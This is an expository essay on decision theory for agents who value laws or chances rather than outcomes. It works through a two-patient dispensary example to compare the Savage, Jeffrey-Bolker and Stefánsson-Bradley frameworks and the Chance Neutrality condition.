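# Decision theories for agents that value the laws of the world rather than outcomes

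## What does it mean to value a law rather than an outcome?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and preferences. Most of the theory describes agents who rank outcomes, which are particular results such as who receives a medicine today. But people also seem to care about general regularities, including the ones that fix chances. For example, someone may object that a patient had no chance of getting a medicine, and may still object after learning that the patient would have lost a fair draw anyway. This objection is hard to state as a complaint about who got the medicine.

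### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a person deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. Her acts are her options, which are to live on the boat or stay in her home town. The states are conditions outside her control that matter to the choice, here whether the boat is seaworthy. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as a year afloat with storm damage. She does not know which state is actual, so she has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. She also has utilities, which are numbers that represent how much she prefers some outcomes to others.

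Suppose her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5. A year on a sound boat has utility 200 for her, a year on a damaged one 20, and a year at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence in the state that leads to it:

- Live on the boat: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110
- Stay at home: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

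If she maximises expected utility, she moves onto the boat.

Utilities represent only an agent's preferences, including her preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This method works whether or not her preferences are sensible. As Thoma notes, expected utility theory excludes some combinations of preferences but leaves the content of an agent's ends open, so a preference is not irrational merely because it is about laws.

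The focus on outcomes comes from the best-known models, which assign utility to outcomes. In the theories of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) and of Leonard Savage (1954), as *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) points out, the axioms guarantee that a utility function on consequences can represent the agent's preferences. Richard Jeffrey's theory is less restrictive, since an agent can also assign utility to states and acts. An agent whose preferences depend only on which particular outcomes occur is an outcome-valuer. Decision theorists would call it a consequentialist, but that word also names a moral doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most prominent form of that doctrine holds that the rightness of an act depends only on the consequences of the act or of something related to it, such as a general rule. A miser who cares only about his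 bank balance is an outcome-valuer, but he may have no views on morality.

### The dispensary

A dispensary receives one dose of a medicine each day. Two patients, Ann and Bo, need it equally and would benefit equally. Under law E, each has a 1/2 chance of getting the dose every day, regardless of what happened on earlier days. Under law R, Ann always gets it. Suppose the pharmacist tosses a coin every morning under either law, but the result determines who gets the dose only under E.

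| | Coin lands for Ann | Coin lands for Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Law E | Ann gets the dose | Bo gets the dose |
| Law R | Ann gets the dose | Ann gets the dose |

An outcome-valuer who only counts doses might assign utility 1 to a day on which a needy patient gets a dose. Her expected utility for a day under E is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and it is the same for a day under R. She is therefore indifferent between the two laws and would pay nothing to replace one with the other.

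A law-valuer prefers E even in the left-hand column of the table, where the coin lands for Ann and she gets the dose under either law. In that case the day goes identically for everyone, leaving aside what Bo knows or feels about it. More generally, a law-valuer is an agent who prefers some laws to others even when the particular outcomes it cares about are held fixed. A pure law-valuer cares only about which laws hold. Once E is in place, it has no further interest in who gets today's dose or whether the dose cures anyone. Few people are likely to be like that, since most who are drawn to E presumably want patients to get better too.

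Someone can prefer E to R without being a law-valuer. Suppose a person wants Ann and Bo to end up with equal numbers of doses. Over two days, E gives a 1/2 chance of one dose each and R gives no chance of it, so she prefers E. But she would like strict alternation even better, with Ann served one day and Bo the next, because it guarantees the even split. She values E only as a way to get that outcome. A law-valuer who wants each patient to have an equal chance every day would prefer E to alternation.

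The 1/2 in law E is a chance, an objective probability that is a feature of the world rather than of anyone's beliefs. If Bo is wrongly convinced that the pharmacist favours Ann, his credence that he will get the dose is close to zero, even though his chance of getting it is 1/2. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, the only thing Bradley (2014) needs to assume about chances is that, if they are to matter, people must be able to be right or wrong about them.

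Bradley explains that, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a chance *x* of a good is worth *x* times the value of the good. Half a chance of a dose is then worth half a dose. Ann's and Bo's half chances together are worth one dose, which is what R delivers, so E has no advantage. Bradley thinks this rule is wrong as a general account of what people may reasonably value. One of his examples is a mountain climber who has no wish to die but would see little value in a climb with no risk of death or injury. Another is the difference people feel between having no lottery ticket and having a ticket that does not win. The ticket is the better parallel to Bo, who gets nothing under R and nothing when he loses the draw under E, but at least had a chance under E. The climber is a weaker parallel because she may value her own courage, with the risk only a condition of showing it.

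### What a preference can attach to

The dose-counter, the person who wants an even split and the law-valuer all have views about the dispensary, but they value different things. We need to distinguish four things an agent might value: the state of the world at a time, a whole history, a law or chance, and the agent's own conduct. The vocabulary for the first three comes from the philosophy of physics.

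*Laws of Physics* (Chen, 2023) defines the state of the world at a time as the arrangement of all material objects, with their properties, at that instant. For a universe of particles, this is a list of each particle's position and mass. (In a decision table, "state" has a looser sense and covers any condition outside the agent's control.) In the dispensary, the state on the last day of the month includes who is well, who is ill and how many doses each patient's file records. Someone who cares only about that state does not mind how the world arrived at it.

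A history is everything that happens in a world from beginning to end. Chen pictures it as a single curve through the space of possible states. Different histories can lead to the same tally. Giving doses in the order Ann, Ann, Bo, Bo leaves each patient with two doses after four days, and so does the order Ann, Bo, Ann, Bo. Someone who dislikes long waits will prefer the second history. An outcome-valuer can still have this preference, because an outcome can be as long and detailed as one likes. Wei Dai (2009) gives an agent preferences of roughly this kind in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He treats the universe as a computer program and defines the agent's utility function over the ways such programs might run. He also allows that people may have direct preferences about mathematical structures, which is much closer to caring about laws.

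In Chen's account, the laws determine which of all the histories one could describe are physically possible. In the dispensary, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences of who gets the dose over a week. R allows only the one in which Ann gets all seven doses, while E allows all 128, each with a chance of 1/128. The sequence of seven doses for Ann is therefore possible under both laws. If it comes up and a person still prefers E to R for that week, that preference cannot be about which patient got which dose.

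The two weeks differ in what would have happened if there had been an extra dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* discusses a standard pair of examples of this kind of difference. No gold sphere is a mile across, and no uranium sphere is either. The fact about gold is an accident, since nobody has piled up that much of it, whereas uranium's critical mass makes a sphere of that size impossible. Under E, Ann's seven doses are like the fact about gold, because Bo would have had an even chance of getting an extra dose on the seventh day. Under R, Ann would have got that dose too. Philosophers dispute whether laws govern events, as Chen holds, or only summarise them, as David Lewis held. For Lewis, the laws belong to whatever true description of the world best combines simplicity with strength.

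### Rules and statutes

An agent can also have preferences about its own conduct. A rule-follower applies a rule to its own acts, whether or not the rule holds elsewhere. The best-known model is Robert Nozick's account of rights. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates it with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent person. Nozick treats rights as "side-constraints" on what anyone may do, so the sheriff may not kill the one even to save the ten. The sheriff would have a strong case for the execution if saving innocent lives were simply a goal to promote.

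A pharmacist who always tosses the coin could face a choice like the sheriff's. An official promises her that ten other dispensaries will switch from R to E if she gives today's dose to Ann without a toss. If she is a rule-follower, she refuses, because her rule concerns what she does, and she may be untroubled that R prevails everywhere else. If she is a law-valuer who cares how dispensaries in general work, she has good reason to accept. A law-valuer who values a law with no exceptions anywhere does not have this reason, because her own lapse would be an exception.

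E and R are regularities in what actually happens, not policies that someone has adopted. If a notice on the dispensary wall orders a daily coin toss, but the pharmacist ignores it and gives every dose to Ann, then the house rule is a coin toss but the law that holds is R. People can break a house rule or a statute and leave it in force, whereas a single dose to Bo would make R false. Essential Scholars (2022) draws a similar contrast in explaining Nozick: "I can't murder Bob" and "I can't be in two places at once" look alike, but only the second describes something physically impossible. If the legislature replaced an equal-chances statute with one that favoured Ann, a person who obeys statutes would change her behaviour, but a law-valuer who preferred E would still prefer it.

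### From preferences to choices

Preferring E does not by itself settle what to do, particularly for someone with no power to install it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge acts by what they cause, and under evidential decision theory (EDT), by how good the news of performing them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as efficacy versus auspiciousness. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai's post introduced, an agent should follow the policy that was best before the agent learned anything. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a policy as a complete mapping from observations to actions.

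The three views give the same advice in many everyday cases. They can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not bring about, which matters for anyone who cares about laws. A pharmacist who tosses her coin does not make pharmacists elsewhere toss theirs. But if she believes that pharmacists think alike, her toss is welcome evidence that the others toss theirs too.

UDT also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as valuing conduct. *UDT agents as deontologists*, a 2010 forum post, suggests that the updateless agent can be read as a kind of rule-follower. On this reading, the agent cares only whether its present act maximises a fixed function that its builders gave it, not about what results. One commenter objected that this reading would fit any possible agent. The objection has force, because even the pharmacist who takes the official's offer could be following a rule of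 taking such offers. Calling someone a rule-follower is informative only if the rule has some content beyond "do whatever my other preferences recommend".

No single text founded this subject, and it has no agreed name. The relevant work is spread across the philosophy of probability, the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists, Kantian models of choice (in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do) and forum discussions of UDT and AI alignment. Titles are a poor guide to it, since *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, for instance, uses the usual framework of acts, outcomes, credences and utilities, with preferences over the outcomes. "Law-valuer" and "outcome-valuer" are working labels for a distinction that has several names in these literatures.

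## Can standard decision theory represent an agent who values laws?

The woman choosing whether to live on a boat already had credences and utilities and only had to combine them. Decision theorists also work in the opposite direction, starting from an agent's preferences. According to a representation theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks her options by expected utility for some choice of utilities and, in most versions, credences. A law-valuer may fit one such theorem and not another, because the theorems differ in what the agent has to rank. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks lotteries, Savage's ranks acts, and Jeffrey's ranks propositions.

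### Lotteries over outcomes

A lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four axioms for ranking lotteries. The ranking must be complete (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Continuity requires that, if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that, if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, for some utility function on outcomes.

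Suppose the outcomes are "Ann gets today's dose" and "Bo gets today's dose", and a law-valuer is indifferent between them because the two patients need the dose equally. Law R gives Ann the dose for certain. Law E gives each patient a half chance, so it differs from R only in replacing half of Ann's chance with an equal chance for Bo. By Independence, swapping an outcome for an equally good one cannot change the value of a lottery, so she has to be indifferent between E and R. If she prefers E, she violates Independence, and no utilities for these two outcomes can represent her preferences.

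A familiar solution is to include more in the description of each outcome. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) discusses this approach for people who would regret winning nothing after turning down a sure million dollars. For them, winning nothing with regret is a different outcome from merely winning nothing. We could likewise distinguish a dose under E from a dose under R, and give the first a utility of 4 and the second a utility of 1, whoever gets the dose. E is then worth 4 and R is worth 1, as the law-valuer wants.

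But the agent has to rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including the one that yields "Ann gets the dose under E" for certain. This lottery makes sense if it takes place after the coin has landed, but not if its probabilities are the chances that the law fixes, because Ann would then be certain to get the dose and also have only a half chance of getting it.

### Laws as states

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. He proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, together with a utility function over outcomes, by which she maximises expected utility. The probabilities are meant to be her credences.

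Preferences could reveal credences in the following way. Suppose the pharmacist does not know whether E or R holds in her dispensary, and she can choose between an extra dose for her patients if E holds and an extra dose if R holds. If she chooses the first, she seems to think E more likely. This inference works only if a dose is worth as much to her under E as under R. More generally, Savage requires that the desirability of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs, a condition known as state independence.

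Ordinary preferences often violate state independence. Bradley would take £100 over a case of wine, but not if inflation were high. A fuller description of the outcome might remove the violation in his example, because he cares about what the money will buy. A law-valuer, however, cares about the state itself, since she thinks the same dose to the same patient is better under E than under R.

Savage's formal axiom of state independence is weaker than the condition he needs. As Bradley explains, it concerns only the order of outcomes. If the pharmacist prefers a dose to no dose, she must still prefer it given E and given R, but the axiom does not settle whether the size of the difference is the same. She can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms while valuing a dose four times as much under E. The theorem then supplies credences that are not hers. Compare her with a dose-counter, and let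 the utility of no dose be 0 for both of them under either law:

| | Credence in E | Credence in R | Utility of a dose under E | Utility of a dose under R | Expected utility of a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-valuer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Dose-counter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two agents' values match in each part as well as in total. A dose that arrives only if E holds is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the law-valuer and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the dose-counter. A dose that arrives only if R holds is worth 0.5 to both. They will therefore agree about every bet with doses as prizes, so we cannot tell them apart by observing their choices.

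Bradley gives a general recipe for constructing such pairs. It starts with any agent whose utilities are the same in each of *n* states. It then replaces each of her credences with 1/*n* and multiplies her utilities in each state by *n* times her old credence in that state, which leaves her expected utilities unchanged. With two states and credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4, so a utility of 2.5 becomes 4 in the first state and 1 in the second. The uniqueness in Savage's theorem comes from his choosing the version with constant utilities, a choice Bradley calls "entirely arbitrary". Savage's method would represent the law-valuer as 80 per cent confident that E holds, when she is only 50 per cent confident and likes E.

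The example depends on a day without a dose being worth nothing under either law. A law-valuer might well disagree, since she may be glad that E is in force even on a day when the delivery fails. Suppose she assigns 3 to E's being in force, whatever happens, and adds 1 for a dose. With credences of 0.5, a dose only if E holds is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to her, and a dose only if R holds is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. She is indifferent between the two bets, so Savage's method now gets her credences right. But her preferences between acts don't reveal that she values E. The 3 adds 1.5 to the expected utility of every act, so she has the same preferences between acts as a dose-counter with the same credences.

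The problem is worst for a pure law-valuer. If her acts cannot change the law, she is indifferent between all of them, both given E and given R. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, and he takes this to mean that she is certain it will not occur. By that definition, she is certain that neither law holds. Savage avoids this absurdity with an axiom that requires the agent to prefer some act to another, so his theorem does not apply to her, even though she may have definite beliefs about which law is in force.

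### Laws as parts of outcomes

So far the laws have been states, which Savage requires to be independent of what the agent does. That suits a pharmacist who finds herself under one law or the other, but not an official deciding whether to install E, because the law is then part of what her act brings about. Even for the pharmacist, there is a reason to include the law in the outcomes, since Savage wanted outcomes to be specific enough that the state makes no further difference to their value. "A dose under E" seems to meet that standard.

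Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, or "act", including incoherent ones. John Broome named this requirement the Rectangular Field Assumption. Take two states, E and R, and four outcomes: a dose under E, no dose under E, a dose under R and no dose under R. There are 4² = 16 acts. Only two of the outcomes are possible in state E, and only the other two in state R, so just 2 × 2 = 4 acts are coherent. The other twelve include one that yields a dose under E even if R holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an act that lets someone drink lemonade in hot weather while the weather is cold. Describing outcomes more fully to make state independence plausible creates more incoherent acts.

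Bradley recounts that Robert Aumann made an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry" and that an agent can find an act attractive or unattractive even if it isn't available. Bradley thinks this underrates the problem. In his example, one outcome of a life insurance policy is that it pays out and the holder is dead, and Savage's agent has to consider getting that outcome in states where she is alive. The comparison with geometry also seems to fail for the law-valuer, because someone could draw a construction line, but there is no possible situation in which R holds and a patient gets a dose under E.

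Savage also suggested to Aumann that a consequence is ultimately an experience. Bradley doubts that this secures state independence, since he would not prefer amusement to sadness if a close friend had just died. The suggestion creates a further problem for the law-valuer, because she prefers E even when the day goes identically for everyone. If outcomes were experiences, no difference in outcomes could explain that preference.

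A decision theory can do without most of the impossible acts. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, start from Savage's example of a man finishing an omelette that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he does not know whether the sixth is rotten. Savage needs a constant act, one with the same outcome in every state, that yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that, for problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other whatever happens.

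Their method uses two constant acts, such as getting a cup of tea and getting no tea. The agent's bets with tea as the prize reveal her credences. To find the utility of another act that she ranks between the two, we look for an event for which she would be as happy with the act as with a bet that gives her tea if the event occurs and no tea otherwise. Her credence in that event is the act's utility. A law-valuer could use this method without ever considering a dose under E in a state where R holds.

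But she needs two outcomes whose values the law does not affect. Tea might qualify, but we cannot tell from her bets that it does, because Bradley's recipe applies to tea as well as to doses. If she enjoys her tea four times as much under E, the method will again overstate her credence in E. The method also cannot help a pure law-valuer, who does not care about tea.

### Laws as propositions

Jeffrey removed the division between states and consequences. In his theory the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what she will do. According to Bradley, whether a proposition counts as a state or a consequence depends on who is deciding, so rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who can perform rain dances. Law E can likewise be a state for the pharmacist and a consequence for the official. An agent can say how good E is without first attaching it to a dose.

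The number that Jeffrey assigns to a proposition is its desirability, which measures how good the proposition would be as news. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability axiom is:

Des(X or Y) = [P(X) × Des(X) + P(Y) × Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Here P is the agent's credence, so the desirability of "X or Y" is an average of the desirabilities of X and Y, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, X and Y need not be ultimate outcomes, because one can divide each further in the same way.

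Let the pharmacist be a pure law-valuer with a credence of 0.6 in E and 0.4 in R. E has desirability 1 for her and R has desirability 0, regardless of who gets today's dose. Under E, Ann and Bo are equally likely to get it, and under R Ann always does:

| | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| E holds and Ann gets the dose | 0.3 | 1 |
| E holds and Bo gets the dose | 0.3 | 1 |
| R holds and Ann gets the dose | 0.4 | 0 |

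Ann can get the dose under either law, so the desirability of her getting it is (0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. Bo can get it only under E, so the desirability of his getting it is 0.3/0.3 = 1. These values make the pharmacist look as if she favours Bo.

Given E, the pharmacist is indifferent between the patients, as the first two rows show. She welcomes a dose for Bo because it rules out R, while a dose for Ann makes R more likely. A friend of Bo's who assigned desirability 1 to Bo's getting the dose and 0.43 to Ann's getting it, under either law, would agree with the pharmacist about these two propositions but disagree with her about the rows of the table. The desirabilities also don't settle whether she should give Bo the dose if she gets the chance. Jeffrey would judge that act by her credences on the supposition that she performs it, but causal decision theorists reject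 this rule.

Because the weights in Jeffrey's theory are the agent's own credences, "or" does not obey anything like von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom. Herrmann (2023) illustrates this with his own preferences in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. He would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars in the post than have fine weather next week. But he prefers "nuclear war or fine weather" to "nuclear war or a billion dollars", because the billion is so unlikely that if the second proposition is true, war is almost certain. A lottery could fix the chance of war at the same figure in both cases, whereas Jeffrey's theory uses the probabilities the agent already assigns.

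### What the preferences leave open

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which is why many people call the framework Jeffrey–Bolker. The theorem requires the agent's ranking of propositions to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy two further axioms. Averaging requires "X or Y" to lie between X and Y in the ranking when the two are incompatible. Impartiality, which is less intuitive, uses a certain pattern of preferences to test whether two propositions are equally probable, and requires the test to give the same result however one runs it.

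This test can be applied to the pure law-valuer, about whom Savage's method reveals nothing. She is indifferent between "E holds and Ann gets the dose" and "E holds and Bo gets the dose". Joining each of these by "or" to R, which she likes less, gives two new propositions. Both have desirability 0.3/0.7, so she is indifferent between them too. If she thought one of the original propositions more probable, she would prefer the combination that contained it, because R would have less weight there. Her preferences therefore show that she thinks Ann and Bo are equally likely to get the dose under E. Jeffrey admitted that Impartiality has little independent appeal: "The axiom is there because we need it".

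Even so, Bolker's theorem does not single out one set of credences. If P and Des represent an agent's preferences, then so do

Des′ = (*a*Des + *b*) / (*c*Des + *d*) and P′ = P × (*c*Des + *d*),

provided that *ad* − *bc* is positive, *c*Des + *d* is positive for every proposition, and the new credences still add up to 1. Setting *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0, *c* = −1.25 and *d* = 1.75 lowers the pharmacist's credence in E from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves her ranking untouched:

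| News | Desirability with credence 0.6 in E | Desirability with credence 0.3 in E |
|---|---|---|
| Bo gets today's dose | 1 | 1 |
| No news | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ann gets today's dose | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| R holds | 0 | 0 |

If E has desirability 1 and R has desirability 0, the desirability of any piece of news equals the pharmacist's credence in E after she hears it. If she starts out less confident in E, the values between 0 and 1 fall, but their order stays the same. Her preferences therefore show which news favours E more strongly, but not how confident she is in E, or even whether she thinks E more likely than R.

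Herrmann lists conditions that would make the credences unique. One is that desirability has no upper or lower limit. The pharmacist cannot meet it, because all her desirabilities are averages of 0 and 1. Another, which James Joyce favours, is that we also know which propositions she thinks more probable. If she thinks E more likely than R, that alone excludes 0.3. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions are identical if they order infinitely many propositions in the same way, so a full set of such comparisons is enough. It also follows that if an agent's preferences are compatible with several probability functions, some of those functions order a pair of propositions differently.

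The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Many of them distrust any claim about a person's beliefs that goes beyond what her preferences reveal. Joyce thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on a person's preferences to settle her beliefs. The dispensary example supports Joyce. The law-valuer was 50 per cent confident in E, but Savage's method gave her a unique credence of 0.8, so it seems better to ask her what she believes.

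### Richness and austerity

Herrmann gives a more general argument for Jeffrey–Bolker, starting from the idea that an agent should be able to think of herself as part of the world. He draws two conditions from this idea. Richness requires a model of the agent to cover everything she reasons about, including herself and her own acts. Austerity requires the model to include only what she regards as genuinely possible.

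He argues that Savage's theory fails both. Savage's agent has credences about states but none about what she will do. And if her states include rain and her outcomes include nuclear war, she has to rank an act that leads to war if it rains and to peace if it does not. Jeffrey had already objected that to take such a gamble seriously, an agent would have to revise her views about the causes of war and weather so drastically that her ranking of it would be worthless. In Jeffrey's own theory, she can combine the propositions about rain and war with "and", "or" and "not", but she never has to suppose that one brings about the other.

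The complaint is even stronger for an agent who values laws. Someone who considers an act that makes rain lead to war has to change her mind about meteorology, which she may not care about. But the pharmacist has to change her mind about which law is in force, the one thing she does care about, if she tries to imagine an act that yields a dose under E while R holds.

A defender of Savage could reply that his framework also allows richness, since a "state" can be anything that, together with an act, determines an outcome, and so could include facts about the agent's character or past choices. This answers only part of the objection, because Savage's states have to be independent of the agent's acts and so don't provide credences about the choice she is now making. The defender could add that Jeffrey–Bolker is also demanding, since its agent has to rank an enormous collection of propositions,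 each of which divides into more specific ones without end. That is far more structure than a ranking of the options in front of her, and nobody has shown that austerity needs all of it.

Richness faces a separate difficulty, because it is not always clear what an agent can meaningfully consider. Suppose someone chooses between two envelopes every day for a week, one of them containing $100, and a drug erases her memory each night. The experimenter puts the money in a random envelope on the first day, and after that in whichever envelope she did not choose the day before. If her credence that today's money is in the first envelope is always 0.5, she will expect to make $350 by always choosing that envelope, but she can win at most $100. If she instead decides the second envelope is the better bet and always chooses it, the money will always be in the first from the second day on. One diagnosis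 is that "today's money is in the first envelope" is not a proper proposition until someone specifies which day "today" refers to. "Ann gets today's dose" also needs a specified day, but a date is enough when the pharmacist knows what day it is.

The most important objection for law-valuers concerns austerity. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions to which she gives a credence above zero, but she can give zero credence to something she thinks possible. Suppose the pharmacist knows only that Ann has some fixed chance of getting the dose each day, and spreads her credence evenly over all the values from 0 to 1. Her credence that the chance is exactly 1/2 is then zero, as it is for every other exact value. She therefore cannot rank Law E, even if it is the law she would most like to hold. She can still rank the proposition that Ann's chance is between 0.49 and 0.51, but she can prefer exactly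 equal chances only if she gives that hypothesis positive credence.

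## What formal condition separates a law-valuer from an outcome-valuer?

Jeffrey's agent can rank the proposition that Law E holds, but his theory does not connect E with the 50% chance it gives each patient. *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2015) makes this connection by extending the theory to propositions about chances. The extended theory is the most developed formalism that can represent both outcome-valuers and law-valuers. When laws differ in the chances they give, its Chance Neutrality condition separates the two kinds of agent.

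### Worlds paired with chances

Stefánsson and Bradley take the basic possibilities to be pairs ⟨*w*, *ch*⟩ of a base world and a chance function. The base world settles every fact except the chances, including who gets each dose in the dispensary. The chance function assigns a chance to every factual proposition. "Ann gets the dose" is then the set of all pairs in which she gets it, whatever the chances were. "Ann has a half chance of the dose" is the set of all pairs whose chance function assigns one half to her getting it, whoever gets it.

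The agent has credences and desirabilities for both kinds of proposition and for their combinations, so she can compare "E holds and Ann gets the dose" with "R holds and Ann gets the dose", which is the comparison that matters to a law-valuer. A proposition that states the chance of every possible prize plays the role of a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery. For a single day, law E is the proposition that Ann and Bo each have a half chance.

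Chances change over time, and on most theories Ann's chance becomes 1 once she has won the coin toss, so strictly each chance proposition needs a date. In the dispensary, the relevant chances are those just before the morning toss.

### Deriving expected utility

Stefánsson and Bradley state three theses about chance. Suppose the agent will get exactly one of the prizes A₁, A₂ and so on, and let *Ch* be the proposition that the chances of these prizes are α₁, α₂ and so on.

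- **Principal Principle:** P(Aᵢ | *Ch*) = αᵢ. An agent who knows the chance of something should have the same credence in it. The principle comes from David Lewis.
- **Chance Neutrality:** Des(*Ch* and Aᵢ) = Des(Aᵢ). Once the agent knows that she has a prize, its earlier chance makes no difference to how good the news is.
- **Linearity:** Des(*Ch*) = α₁Des(A₁) + α₂Des(A₂) + … The desirability of a lottery is the average desirability of its prizes, weighted by their chances.

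Linearity is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility rule, restated for propositions. It need not be a separate assumption, because it follows from the other two theses and Jeffrey's desirability axiom. For Law E, the proof has three steps:

1. E can hold with Ann getting the dose or with Bo getting it. By Jeffrey's axiom, Des(E) = P(Ann | E) × Des(E and Ann) + P(Bo | E) × Des(E and Bo).
2. By Chance Neutrality, E adds nothing once we know who got the dose. So Des(E) = P(Ann | E) × Des(Ann) + P(Bo | E) × Des(Bo).
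3. By the Principal Principle, both credences are 1/2. So Des(E) = ½Des(Ann) + ½Des(Bo).

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject Jeffrey's axiom, Chance Neutrality or the Principal Principle. The Principal Principle needs some qualification, because if a reliable oracle reveals that the coin will land for Ann, the pharmacist should be certain that it will, even though the chance is 1/2. Lewis also had to revise the principle to fit his view that chances depend on what actually happens, but the proof works with the revised version too.

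### Which step the law-valuer rejects

Take the pure law-valuer whose credence in E was 0.6. Ann's getting the dose had desirability 0.43 for her, and Bo's getting it had desirability 1. Her values differ from those that the two conditions on desirability require:

| Proposition | Value required | Condition that requires it | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E holds and Ann gets the dose | 0.43 | Chance Neutrality | 1 |
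| E holds | ½ × 0.43 + ½ × 1 = 0.71 | Linearity | 1 |
| R holds | 0.43 | Linearity | 0 |

She gives a credence of 0.3 to "E holds and Ann gets the dose", which is half of her 0.6 credence in E, so she satisfies the Principal Principle. She also satisfies Jeffrey's axiom, which we used to calculate the 0.43, but she rejects Chance Neutrality.

However, an agent can violate Chance Neutrality without valuing chances. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that a disease's rarity may be bad news for someone who has it, because doctors are less likely to have developed a treatment. Similarly, someone who wants Ann and Bo to get equal numbers of doses over the week will still hope for E after hearing that Ann got today's dose, because if E is true, Bo is likely to get some of the others.

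They therefore give a second version, Chance Neutrality\*, which applies only once the agent knows the entire base world. Suppose Ann gets all seven doses in a week, and a law-valuer assigns 1 to each dose and adds 3 if E is in force. The week is then worth 10 to the law-valuer under E and 7 under R. If she thought the two laws equally likely beforehand, the news that Ann got all seven doses has desirability 7.02, because R makes that sequence 128 times as likely as E does. Chance Neutrality\* requires the value under E to be 7.02, but it is 10, so she violates the condition. The person who wants an even split gives this week the same low value under both laws, and so satisfies it.

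Linearity would be a less reliable test, since it does not imply Chance Neutrality even for agents who obey the Principal Principle. For example, a spectator who enjoys upsets might think it equally likely that Ann's chance of the dose is 1/4 and that it is 3/4, with Bo getting it otherwise. She values the day 3 more if the patient with the smaller chance gets the dose, and 1 less if the favourite does. Before the draw, the expected bonus is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0 under either law, so her values are linear and she is indifferent between the laws. But if Ann gets the dose, she would rather Ann had been the underdog. She is a law-valuer because she prefers one law to the other with the outcome fixed, and this preference violates Chance Neutrality but not Linearity.

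The test also assumes that the same history can occur under different chances. Stefánsson and Bradley leave this open, allowing for theories on which each base world has exactly one chance function. On such a theory, a week in which Ann gets seven doses would determine the chances. Everyone would then automatically satisfy Chance Neutrality\*, however much they cared about laws.

### Diamond's coin toss

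The dispensary resembles an example that the economist Peter Diamond used in 1967 to object to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism. An official can give an indivisible good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a fair coin. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe each option by both its outcomes and its chances. In each pair below, Robbie's share or chance comes first.

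| Option | Outcome if heads | Outcome if tails | Chances before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Give it to Bobbie | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Toss the coin | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

Many people would toss the coin to decide which man gets the good, even if they think the two outcomes equally good. As with the preference for E over R, no utilities for these outcomes can represent the preference for tossing, because the average of two equal numbers is no higher than either. The last column shows what is missing from the other two.

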